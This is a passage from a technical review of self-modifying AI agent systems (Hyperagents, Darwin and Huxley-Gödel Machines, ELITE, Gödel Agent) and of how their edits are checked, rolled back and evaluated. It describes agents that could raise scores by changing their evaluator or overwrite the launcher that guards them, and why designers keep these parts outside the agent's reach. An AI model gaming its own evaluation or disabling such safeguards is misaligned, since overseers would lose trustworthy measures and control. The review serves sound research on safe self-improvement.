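| Hyperagent, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full hyperagent significantly outperformed every version except the hand-adapted DGM. Matching that version is still useful because the hyperagent needed no manual work for each field. In robotics, the hyperagent almost always got the robot to jump, whereas the adapted DGM often only got it to stand tall.

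A coin flip would be right half the time on paper review, but the starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, which *Hyperagents* describes as a failure of the interface. Much of the rise from 0 to 0.71 therefore came from learning to give answers in a readable format. A median of zero for a reduced version means that at least three of its five runs never learned to do this. These ablations show that a fixed meta agent with a one-sentence prompt is bad at noticing and repairing a basic fault, but they are much weaker evidence on whether editing the meta agent leads to better judgments once the fault is gone. A better comparison for that question is the human-designed reviewer from The AI Scientist v2, which scored 0.63, within the hyperagent's confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.75.

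### Transfer to mathematics grading

The researchers also tested more directly whether the edited meta agents had become better at improving other agents. They gave hyperagents from the paper review and robotics runs a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The grader assigns each solution one of four marks, and its score is the share of its marks that match those of human experts.

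For this test, the researchers froze the meta agent and gave it 50 iterations to produce better task agents. They measured the gain in test score from the first task agent to the best one, which they called imp@50. Any advantage therefore had to come from what the meta agent had acquired before the test. The researchers also transferred the two halves of the hyperagent separately.

| Transferred from earlier runs | Median gain | 95% interval |
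|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both halves | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing in a similar test. This result is clearer evidence of learning to improve than the DGM's ablation, because it separates skill at editing from skill at the task. It is also stronger than the result of *Bilevel Autoresearch*, where runs with and without new search code had overlapping results.

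The output format accounts for some of the gain here too. The first task agents again scored zero, either because of the format or because they came from another field, while picking one of the four marks at random would be right a quarter of the time. The researchers also chose which hyperagents to transfer by how much their descendants had improved, so the result describes the best improvers from each run, not typical ones.

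The edited meta agents had acquired a performance tracker and a persistent memory. The tracker records the score of every generation and compares recent averages with older ones. The agent writes its conclusions in the memory. According to one entry, generation 55 had the best accuracy in paper review, 63 percent, but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was better balanced. According to a later entry, generation 66 accepted 94 percent of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52 percent. The agent attributed this to an overcorrection and rewrote the review prompt with clear grounds for rejection and explicit thresholds.

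Adding the tracker and the memory was a structural change, since the first meta agent had nothing like them. But in this example the agent used them to adjust how strict a prompt was, which is close to tuning, so the structural change made the system a better tuner. It is also unclear how much of the transferred skill lies in code and how much in text. In *FreeEvolve*, improved instructions carried over to new tasks without any change to the surrounding code, so a natural next experiment would be transferring only a hyperagent's notes and prompts, or only its code.

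### The fixed parts and longer runs

The hyperagent can edit its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, as well as how often it calls the language model. Each edit has a time limit. The hyperagent cannot edit the language model itself, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The researchers kept these parts fixed to make runs comparable and to stop agents from raising their scores by changing the test. They let hyperagents modify the selection rule in a preliminary experiment, and regard the results as a sign that this is feasible. The DGM ablation suggests that the rule matters, since always choosing the best parent lowered scores by 8 to 10 points.

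The longer runs on mathematics grading show no sign that gains speed up or last longer as a system gets better at improving itself. After 200 iterations in which the meta agent could edit itself, transferred hyperagents reached a median test score of 0.640, not significantly higher than the 0.610 reached without transfer. The earlier experience gave the transferred agents a head start, but those that started from scratch had nearly caught up by the end.

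The comparison between the two experiments is even less favourable. Transferred hyperagents scored 0.630 after 50 iterations with a frozen meta agent, and only 0.640 after 200 iterations with self-modification switched on. These scores may have been close to the limit of what the underlying model can do on this task. ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, scored 0.670, and a hyperagent that started from it reached 0.700. On the full benchmark, that hyperagent was 60.1 percent accurate, compared with 56.1 percent for ProofAutoGrader.

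The November revision of *Hyperagents* describes its results as useful improvements at both levels, obtained with fixed tasks and a frozen model, and adds that they "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

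## Keeping a program working while it rewrites itself

A search over numerical hyperparameters can normally continue after a bad trial because the code that detects failures is separate from the training run. If TPE tries a learning rate that is ten times too high, the run goes badly, the search records a poor score (or a very poor one if the run crashes), and the next trial starts from an intact program.

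A self-edit can damage code that the program needs to detect or repair the mistake. Suppose the bug-fixing agent adds its tool for searching a codebase but misspells a variable in the function that sends messages to the model. After a restart, it crashes on its first message. It can't correct the spelling, because every repair begins with a message to the model. Changing a numeric setting in the scaffold can also disable the agent, for example by setting its step limit to zero, but code edits change something that repair depends on far more often.

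One edit can ruin an agent's performance while leaving it able to run. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, in which a coding agent writes seven edits to its own scaffold, each in a separate copy, and then combines the compatible ones into one new version. In the first successful round of one run, the original solved 60 percent of the 60 programming tasks, six of the edited copies solved between 77 and 83 percent, and the seventh solved only two tasks.

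### One edit from patch to rollback

To add the search tool, the agent has to write a new file and put the tool on the list the scaffold offers the model. A careful system takes such an edit through six stages.

1. The agent writes the patch. It can rewrite a whole file or replace one piece of text. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, a review of systems that edit their scaffolds, call unrestricted rewrites of whole files fragile, because production scaffolds run to tens of thousands of lines. Replacing a piece of text can fail silently. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, point out that the shell command `sed` reports success even if the text to be replaced is not in the file, so the agent may believe it made a change when it didn't.
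2. The system checks the syntax. Python can compile a file without running it, which catches a missing bracket. It does not catch the misspelled variable, because Python looks up most names only when it reaches the line that uses them.
3. The system imports the new code. This runs the statements at the top level of the file and so exposes a missing library. Anything inside a function stays untested until something calls the function.
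4. The system runs a smoke test, a short run that checks basic operation. Scripted replies can stand in for the model. One reply might request the new tool, and the test then checks that the output comes back in the right format and that the agent stops when it should.
5. The system loads the new version in place of the old one.
6. If something goes wrong, the system rolls back to the previous version. This requires a copy of that version and some working code that can restore it.

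ELITE applies most of these checks automatically. Each of the seven edits must change something, compile, import, stay within the permitted files and follow the rules for new libraries. The combined version must also pass smoke tests, which check that every tool call gets a matching reply, that messages come in the right order and that the run ends within a set limit. If it fails, the agent keeps its current code.

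In one run, 41 of 48 edits passed the first set of checks, and five of seven combined versions passed the second. An overcautious type check wrongly rejected six of the seven failed edits, and the other one had changed a file outside its permitted scope. Of the two rejected combinations, one broke the required order of tool messages and the other made too many calls.

The checks are still worth using, because a false alarm loses only one of the seven ideas in a round, while a missed fault can spoil the rest of the run. With the checks switched off, ELITE's final agents averaged 52.0 percent on three benchmarks, compared with 76.1 percent with the checks on and 62.7 percent for the agent before any editing. Both final results are averages of three runs. A few faults can probably do this much damage because ELITE keeps a single line of descent, so every later edit builds on a broken version.

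### Starting a fresh copy

ELITE copies the code into a container, an isolated environment with its own files and installed software, and edits it there, leaving the process that does the editing unchanged. A crash then ends only the copy. ELITE also stops any attempt that is still running after thirty minutes, because no checker can determine for every program whether it will finish. When Xia and colleagues compare the hours used by earlier self-improving systems, they list "infinite loop" for SICA and 1,231 hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

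A fresh process also reads all its code from the new files, so it cannot mix old functions with new ones. But it starts with nothing in memory, so the agent loses its open connections, its current conversation and any half-finished task unless it saved them first. The container may also differ from the machine where the agent will later work, for instance in its installed libraries, so code that passes in the container may still fail on that machine.

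### Changing a program while it runs

Patching a running process avoids the restart. In Python, a function's name is a label attached to a piece of code, and a program can attach the label to different code while it runs. Programmers call this monkey patching. The next call that uses the label runs the new code, but a call already under way finishes with the old code. Other parts of the program may also have stored a reference to the old function and will keep using it. For a while, the process can run a mix of old and new code that nobody has tested together.

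In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an early agent that edits itself this way. It can read its own functions and classes from memory, measure how well its current method of solving problems works, rewrite any of its code, and call its improvement routine again. Its main function calls itself for each new step, and each call uses the latest version of the code. Most agents run in a loop instead, but a loop that is already running would never pick up changes to its own code.

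Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials on mathematics problems in several languages. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 percent of the trials, and 14 percent ended with a worse method than the one they started with. In 4 percent the program terminated unexpectedly, typically because the agent had changed its improvement routine in a way that made further improvement impossible.

The terminations would have been more common without error handling. When an action fails, the agent abandons the rest of its planned actions and passes the error message to the next step. Removing this mechanism lowered accuracy from 64.2 to 49.4 percent. Even so, a 4 percent termination rate is high for a program that is supposed to keep running. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of completing twenty runs in a row would be 0.96²⁰, or about 44 percent. These results are from 2024, and current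 models make fewer coding mistakes. But Gödel Agent can rewrite all of its own code, so a better model could still remove the error handling by accident.

Live-SWE-agent is a more cautious design, although Xia and colleagues also describe it as evolving while it runs. It adds tools but leaves its own loop unchanged. It starts with about 100 lines of code and only a command line, and after every step the agent prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. The model writes each tool as a script and runs it from the command line, so a broken script returns an error message and the loop continues. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this agent solved 75.4 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.6 percent for the same agent without the instructions to write tools.

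This safety considerably limits what the agent can change, since a script cannot alter the loop's control flow or the way it manages the conversation. The agent can also fail without anything crashing. On 50 of the tasks, the small model GPT-5-Nano solved 44 percent with the basic agent but only 14 percent when it could write tools. It misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck repeating itself, even though the scaffold worked correctly throughout. Because the agent starts each task without its old tools, neither the damage from a bad tool nor the benefit of a good one carries over to the next task.

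### Which version is running?

Qu and Lu combined the two approaches in *Bilevel Autoresearch*. Their system overwrites `runner.py`, the file that contains the search procedure, and imports the new version into the running program. If the import fails, the system restores a backup. The import failed for one of the six pieces of code that the full system wrote, because that code used scikit-learn to predict the scores of untried settings and scikit-learn was not installed. The code itself was valid, so listing the available libraries in the prompt might have prevented the failure. Letting the system install libraries would also have solved the problem, but restoring `runner.py` does not uninstall a library or bring back an older version that the installation replaced.

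A worse failure produced no error. In a preliminary run, a bug in how the system registered new modules made it fall back to the original search procedure after every edit, but the system went on as if it had been using its new mechanisms. Qu and Lu found the bug and discarded the run.

Scores are a poor way to detect that a process is still running old code, since two later runs also improved greatly without successfully applied patches. It is safer to put a version number inside the editable code and have the running process write it next to every result. A fingerprint of the file on disk would not have revealed the bug, because the file can be updated while the process keeps using the old version.

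### Memory written by an older version

An edit can be correct and still fail on data that the previous version left behind. Suppose the bug-fixing agent keeps notes between tasks, and the first version stores them as plain text:

`["run the tests with pytest", "settings are in config.py"]`

The agent then edits its memory code to count how often each note helps, so that it can delete useless ones. The new format is

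`[{"text": "run the tests with pytest", "uses": 3}]`

The new code reads the `text` field of every note, but the old notes are plain strings with no fields, so the program crashes on the first one. Tests in a fresh container would not reveal this if they start with an empty memory. A change of meaning is harder to spot than a change of format. If the old version saved a 30-second time limit as `30` and the new one reads it as milliseconds, nothing crashes, but almost every command times out.

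Software engineers deal with this through migration. The file records which format it uses, and a short function converts old notes to the new format, here by giving each one a count of zero. The system should run the conversion on a copy of the agent's real memory before it loads the edit.

Rollback creates the opposite problem. If the new version runs for a day and saves twenty notes before someone finds a fault, the old code cannot read the file when it is restored. Restoring yesterday's file as well loses the twenty notes. Converting the file back to the old format keeps the notes but loses the counts.

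*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can write a reliable way to undo its own changes. In each of 600 tasks, the model had to change a simulated scaffold and specify what to save beforehand and how to restore it. In one example, the change raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. An undo that always sets the limit to 30 fails on any scaffold that started with another value. The correct undo restores the value saved before the change, or deletes the new entry if there was no limit before.

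Of the 600 changes, 478 did what the task required, but 197 of those (41 percent) came with an undo that failed when the researchers tried it from other starting states. Some of these failures were due to the limited undo commands available to the model, which covered only settings, prompts, tools and routing. An automatic solver using the same commands could repair just 48 of the 197. After Sah and colleagues added commands for files, network connections and the order of processing steps, the model repaired 180 within four attempts.

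A plain snapshot, which copies the affected state before a change and puts it back afterwards, worked better than the undo programs. When other changes had affected different parts of the scaffold, the snapshot restored the state in all 300 cases and the undo programs in 243. When other changes had affected the same part, the snapshot succeeded in 159 cases and the undo programs in 131. An agent that can take snapshots should therefore use them, though both methods failed about half the time when changes overlapped. The experiment also left out effects beyond the scaffold. Restoring an edited agent's files does not recall an email it has sent or undo a change it has made to a record on another company's server.

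### Edits that load and still fail

An edit can pass every check because nothing calls the new code. If the agent writes a search tool but doesn't add it to the list of tools given to the model, the file compiles and imports, and the agent behaves as before. A lucky test score might then lead the system to keep the edit. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording which lines run and accepting an edit only if its new code runs on the failures it is supposed to fix.

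Some systems go further and delete code that never runs, which keeps the program small but can remove protection against rare events. A function that reconnects after a network failure will look useless in a week without network failures. Shah and Kathrotia suggest deliberately causing such faults in tests, but this protects only against the faults the tests include.

Edits that work separately can also fail when combined. One edit might shorten the test tool's output to save space, while another adds a check that reads the error details at the end of that output. Each edit passes its own tests, but the first removes the details the second needs. In one experiment that Shah and Kathrotia review, a system that edited all parts of a scaffold at once did worse than the unedited scaffold on new command-line tasks. The remedy was to develop five parts separately and then resolve conflicts when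 merging them.

In ELITE's merging step, for example, the agent combined two edits to its shell tool. The original tool did not report a command's exit code, the number that indicates whether the command succeeded, and it timed out on a command that printed 100,000 lines. One edit added the exit code but still timed out, while another returned all the lines but no exit code. The agent wrote both features into the original tool instead of pasting the two patches together, and the result returned all 100,000 lines with the correct code. However, the merging model has to find such conflicts by reading, and the two rejected combinations show that it sometimes gets them wrong.

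Repeated editing also tends to make the program larger. If the agent adds a rule after each failure and never removes one, its instructions grow and begin to contradict each other. Shah and Kathrotia cite one experiment in which unrestricted editing more than doubled the number of tokens the agent used per task. A limit on edit size that the system tightens over time slows this growth, but it also prevents large clean-ups unless deletions are exempt. Yin and colleagues warn that a self-editing agent may eventually become too complicated for its own model to understand, though they did not investigate when this might happen.

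### Safeguards and their limits

An agent that cannot start needs help from code it did not edit. The usual solution is a launcher, a short program outside the editable code. It starts the newest version and waits for a signal that the agent is working. If no signal arrives within a minute or two, the launcher starts the previous version. The launcher needs its own permissions, because an agent with an unrestricted command line could otherwise overwrite it. Every future version also has to start with the same command and send the same signal. The launcher detects only failures that stop the signal, so it would not have detected GPT-5-Nano's loop.

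Version control, such as git, lets the launcher restore an earlier version of the code. It restores every tracked file exactly, but it usually does not track installed libraries, the agent's memory or running processes, so the restored code may run with newer libraries it has never run with before. A person or a test also has to identify the last good version. If a fault appears only on rare tasks, the agent may have made dozens of edits since introducing it, and restoring a version from before the fault discards all of them.

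Neither safeguard detects an agent that runs well but can no longer edit code, so Zhang and colleagues test each new agent for that ability. An agent that passes may still fail at a harder task, such as reorganizing its own scaffold. The rule for choosing parents in *Hyperagents* has a related gap. It counts only children that compile, so a high-scoring agent whose children never compile keeps its full chance of selection.

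Small edits make it easier to keep the program working, because their faults are easier to find and remove. Some scaffolds provide hooks, which are fixed points, such as before each model call or just before the agent stops, where the agent can insert a short function without changing the main loop. But restricting edits to one place at a time excludes improvements that need several coordinated changes, like the linked edits in the HookEvo experiments.

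## Finding out whether a self-edit helped

An edit that compiles, loads and passes its smoke tests can still make the agent worse. To check for this, most systems run the edited agent on a set of tasks and compare its score with the old agent's. These systems can run only small tests during the search, so the comparison is often close to a guess.

### The noise in a score

If an agent truly solves a share p of all tasks of some kind, its score on n randomly chosen ones has a standard error of

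SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 60, the standard error is √(0.25 / 60) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. An unchanged agent will score below 43.5 or above 56.5 percent on about a third of such tests.

Choosing the highest of many scores biases the result upward. Suppose a system solves half its tasks, and its test scores have a standard deviation of 6.5 points. It writes 20 edits that have no effect, tests each version once and keeps the best. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 1.87 × 6.5 = 12 points too high and appear to solve 62 percent of its tasks.

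| Tasks in the test | Standard error (points) | Excess of the best of 20 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 | 12 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 4 |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The inflated score also makes later improvements harder to detect. If the system records 62 percent as the score to beat, an edit that raises the true success rate from 50 to 55 percent will beat it on a new 60-task test only about one time in eight.

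These figures assume that each variant's luck is independent. In practice, all the variants usually face the same tasks, so an easy set raises every score without favouring any variant. Scores still vary between identical runs, and Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran every combination of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. On 60 tasks, that median would grow to about 4.3 points, and the best of 20 identical variants would look 8 points better than it is. If the variants are equally good overall but solve different tasks, the excess should be between 8 and 12 points.

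Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. Two runs on the same Django issue, for example, began with the same 93 tokens. One then searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

### What better tests cost

Repeated runs reduce this kind of noise. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of δ points, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each of the two agents needs about

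runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 1.5, a gain of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent and a gain of 1 point takes 36, as Bjarnason and colleagues report. Nine runs of 500 tasks for two agents come to 9,000 attempts. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's original price of $350 per 60 tasks, that single comparison would cost about $52,000, more than twice as much as the whole search. Cheap models change the sums a great deal. When Ren and colleagues reran the Darwin Gödel Machine for their study of ELITE, a search with 810 task attempts cost about $45, which would put the same comparison at around $500.

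However, repeated runs do not make up for a small or unrepresentative set of tasks. Running the same 60 tasks a hundred times gives a precise estimate of an agent's performance on those tasks, but not of its performance on others.

Staged testing, which the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* both use, reduces the number of tests run on bad edits. If half of 80 agents fail a first stage of 10 tasks and only the rest go on to another 50, the search needs 2,800 attempts instead of 4,800. But a short first stage also rejects some good agents. If an agent must solve at least one of the 10 tasks to pass, one that solves 20 percent of tasks on average has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, chance of failing. The rule in *Hyperagents* is stricter when a run covers two fields. An agent that fails the first stage in either field gets no full test in the other, and its untested tasks count as zero, so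 an agent that reviews papers well can get a low score for reviewing because its robot code does not compile.

Leaving out tasks that don't distinguish between the agents also shortens evaluation. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports that the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 tasks and fail the same 51, so only 164 of the 500 tasks separate them. *DeltaSelect* (2026) describes a method that compares a baseline and a candidate on a fixed selection of tasks. Such a selection doesn't cover every ability the full benchmark tests, so an edit could damage one of the missing abilities without anyone noticing.

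Held-out tasks, which play no part in the search, deal with selection bias. The best of 20 useless edits will fall back to about 50 percent on new tasks. *Hyperagents* uses three groups of tasks for paper review and mathematics grading: training tasks whose results the meta agent can study, validation tasks for choosing parents and the final agent, and test tasks for the final measurement. Each task can be in only one group, which is a problem when good tasks are scarce. Held-out tasks can also stop protecting against selection bias if researchers look at the result, change the system and test again, because the researchers are then selecting on those tasks themselves.

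### Why credit is harder to assign for code

Evidence about a numeric hyperparameter accumulates across trials, because a trial with a learning rate of 0.04 also provides information about 0.05. Methods such as TPE and CMA-ES use this to combine hundreds of noisy trials. A code edit has no similar nearby values, and it is usually made once, in one version of the program, so the evidence for it is often one noisy difference between two scores.

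The measured effect of an edit also depends on which edits came before it. For example, an agent might solve 50 percent of its tasks. Adding only a log of earlier test results lowers the score to 48 percent, because the log takes up space in the conversation. Adding only a step that chooses between several fixes by reading such a log leaves the score at 50 percent, because there is no log to read. With both edits, the agent solves 56 percent. If the log was added first, it seems to have lowered the score by 2 points and the choosing step to have raised it by 8. If the choosing step was added first, it seems to have had no effect and the log to have raised the score by 6.

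Averaging over the two orders credits the log with 2 points and the choosing step with 4. This division is fair, but it requires the score of every combination of edits. The six edits behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Testing each on 60 tasks at the original price would cost about $22,400, roughly as much as the search itself, and noise would still hide most of the differences.

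A keep-or-revert rule would reject the log and might never reach 56 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive reduces this risk. A new component may also look bad only because it runs with settings tuned for the old one.

An edit that makes an agent better at programming its successors may not raise its own current score. The benefit then appears only in the scores of later agents, mixed with the effects of all the edits made in between.

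### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, first released in 2025, is meant to measure this delayed benefit. It edits coding agents much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does but chooses parents differently. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) borrow the biologist Julian Huxley's term "clade" for an agent and all its descendants.

One study tested whether high-scoring agents produce high-scoring descendants. For every agent in a finished search, it compared the score used to guide the search with the best score among the agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it was 0.27 for SICA and 0.38 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Since 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean no help at all, an agent's score is a weak guide to how well its descendants will do.

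The researchers call this a mismatch between performance and the capacity for self-improvement, but some of it may be noise. If the agents differ by only a few points, a score with an error of 6 points cannot correlate strongly with anything. The best score in a clade also depends on the clade's size, because the best of twenty descendants will usually beat the best of two even if all are equally good.

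The new system estimates an agent's value by pooling all the test results in its clade:

value = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

For example, agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its two children solved 4 and 5 out of 10 each. Agent B solved 9 of 20, and its children solved 7 and 8 out of 10 each. A's own score is higher, at 60 percent against 45. But when the children's results are included, A's clade has 21 successes in 40 attempts, or 52.5 percent, and B's has 24, or 60 percent, so the system favours B. Pooling also bases each estimate on 40 results instead of 20.

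The system chooses an agent by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance exploring against using what already works. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that fits its clade's results, then edits the agent with the highest draw. With these numbers, it would pick B about three times in four at the start of a search. The system narrows the ranges as the budget runs out, and it would pick B about 98 percent of the time with a tenth of the budget left.

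The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from editing. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test each new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it is created, so an agent that has failed nine tasks in a row may still be given a tenth. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time, mostly to agents that have done well so far. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents.

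After the researchers removed the results most directly connected to the outcome, the clade estimate had correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. These correlations are weighted toward agents with more tests. The unweighted correlations are 0.51 and 0.87, and 0.51 is only slightly higher than SICA's 0.44. Each method also grew its own tree of agents, so the methods' correlations come from different data.

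The table compares the best agents after 800 tests, from the same starting agent.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | CPU-hours | Polyglot (%) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine on each benchmark, far too few to show that the new rule finds better agents. Ren and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, later ran both systems three times on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of longer software problems. The averages were 88.3 and 86.7 percent, a difference of one task. The reduction in time was much clearer, from 43.2 hours to 15.7. Part of that reduction comes from running edits and tests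 in parallel, which another system could do without the clade estimate.

A larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent. The gain would be expected to shrink like this, from 8.2 to 5.3 points, if the search had partly overfitted to the tasks it used, though the two sets also differ in difficulty. SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people, solved 39.6 percent of the same Lite tasks with the same model, about one task fewer, so the search matched good human engineering but did not clearly surpass it.

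Wang and colleagues also prove that a system which knew the true value of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters and that only edits use up resources, not proofs or tests. In real searches, tests often use the most. A clade's true value is also the value of the best agent it will eventually produce, while the actual system has only an average over the agents tested so far.

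### An error budget for self-edits

A search can instead require stronger evidence before accepting an edit. A significance test at the 5 percent level is not enough for a long search. If an agent proposes 20 useless edits, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a test that spends a fixed error budget over the whole search. With a total budget of δ, attempt k may use

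α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the intermediate terms cancel when added, so the total never exceeds δ however long the search runs. The probability of ever accepting an edit that doesn't help is therefore at most 5 percent, provided that each test is valid. The system may use any data to find a promising edit, but it must then freeze the candidate and the rule, set aside α_k, and collect fresh results. The α_k counts toward the total even if the attempt fails.

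One version of the test uses only the tasks on which the old and new agents differ. If the new agent solves 8 tasks that the old one fails, and fails 4 that the old one solves, the net gain of 4 tasks is weak evidence that the edit helped, because 12 coin tosses give 8 or more heads 19 percent of the time. The new agent would have to solve at least 10 of the 12 to pass on the first attempt, and all 12 on the tenth, which would be a gain of 20 percentage points on a 60-task test.

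Real improvements can easily fail such a test. In a simulation with a modest real gain and up to 512 observations per attempt, an ordinary test at the 5 percent significance level accepted the edit 29 percent of the time. At the stricter level allowed on the tenth attempt, the test accepted it less than 5 percent of the time.

Wu and colleagues also simulated 2,000 searches for a good setting of a numerical method. Accepting edits after eight quick comparisons let in at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 percent of the searches. Using the error budget let in none and raised the final success rate from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but it took 8.9 times as many comparisons. A plain 5 percent test on fresh data did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons, so the benefit came from confirming results on new data, not from the budget. On a stricter version of the problem, even eight quick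 comparisons let in no useless or harmful changes.

Their demonstration on a real network tested proposals to train an image classifier at lower learning rates. The first proposal raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 randomly drawn confirmation images and passed the test. The second had raised accuracy by 0.43 points on the development images used to choose it, but it failed the test because the gain vanished on the confirmation images. Only the new model was right on 401 of those images, and only the old model was right on 405.

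Both proposals were tuning changes, and the demonstration had only two attempts. Checking 25,000 images with both models took about half a minute. For a coding agent, the same number of paired comparisons means 50,000 attempts at software tasks, which would cost roughly $3,000 to $290,000 at the prices mentioned above. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies a similar test to an agent's changes to its own scaffold, but the agent can change only a step limit, a threshold for forcing an edit, and guidance on strategy. An accepted edit also changes the conditions for testing later ones, and the paper does not prove that the combined method is safe.

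### Doing without the score

ELITE, which writes seven edits in separate copies and merges the compatible ones, runs no benchmark tasks during its search. Ren and colleagues use a language model's reading of the code instead of a benchmark score.

The model begins with the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes. It writes seven proposals, each describing a weakness visible in the code, a way to fix it, and the criteria for a complete fix. Once there is a modified copy of the program for each proposal, the model reads a summary of each copy, picks one to three, and reads their full patches. It has to judge whether the new mechanisms complement, duplicate or contradict one another, and whether any is unfinished or needlessly complicated. It then combines the chosen changes into a single design in the original program. Automatic checks establish that this merged version works,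 but they don't measure whether it is better.

Reading a self-edit's code can catch faults that a short benchmark might miss. One edit let the editing tool replace text that only resembled what the agent had asked for. In a test, the agent asked to change `timeout_s`, which did not exist, and the tool changed `timeout_ms` instead. The model that merged the edits had limited the tool to ignoring differences in trailing spaces, and the merged version correctly rejected the request.

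The table shows average success rates over three searches with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks guided the two Gödel machines, while the other two sets, of 50 tasks each, were new to every system.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Tests during search | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 810 | $45 |
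| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 800 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 0 | $8 |

The two systems that used scores gained 27 and 28 points on the tasks they searched with, and almost nothing on the others. Lucky runs probably don't explain the gains, because the researchers tested the final agents after the search had ended. The edits had probably adapted to the 60 search tasks or to that kind of task. ELITE improved on all three sets, but on the new ones it beat the Huxley-Gödel Machine by only about four tasks on Verified and two on Polyglot.

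One variant of ELITE tested the seven copies on 30 Pro tasks in every round and kept the best one instead of merging them. It scored 91.7 percent on Pro, 70.0 percent on Verified and 62.0 percent on Polyglot. It beat ELITE on Pro, the benchmark used for testing, but scored lower on the other two. In another variant, a language model chose one copy just by reading the code, and the scores were 83.3 percent on Pro, 68.0 percent on Verified and 64.0 percent on Polyglot. Most of ELITE's advantage therefore seems to come from merging, not from choosing the best copy. Each variant ran only once.

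Without scores, a search can't detect when an update lowers the agent's performance. In one run, ELITE accepted five updates that together raised the agent's success on Pro from 60.0 to 86.7 percent, but two of the five lowered it. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE scored below both Gödel machines on Pro but still above them on the new tasks.

The starting agent also had faults that any experienced programmer could see, such as a shell tool that did not report whether a command had failed. Ren and colleagues expect the problems left after such repairs to depend more on how the agent behaves on tasks, and reading code may reveal little about that. They still improved mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5. In a single run, it solved seven more of the 60 tasks on Pro, four more of the 50 on Verified and three more of the 50 on Polyglot. These results are encouraging,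 but the gains on Verified and Polyglot are within the noise.

### The evaluator as a fixed part

An edit can raise a score without improving the ability the score is supposed to measure, so designers keep the evaluator outside the code the agent may edit. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the confirmation data, the acceptance test and the record of the error budget in a protected layer. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that its fixed evaluation "limits full self-modifiability".

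Once a system can change what counts as success, it can no longer show that its other changes were improvements. Better engineering alone will not fix this, because scores are comparable only if they come from the same test. If version 4 of an agent scores 70 percent on the original test and version 5 scores 80 percent on a test it wrote itself, nobody can tell from those scores which is better.

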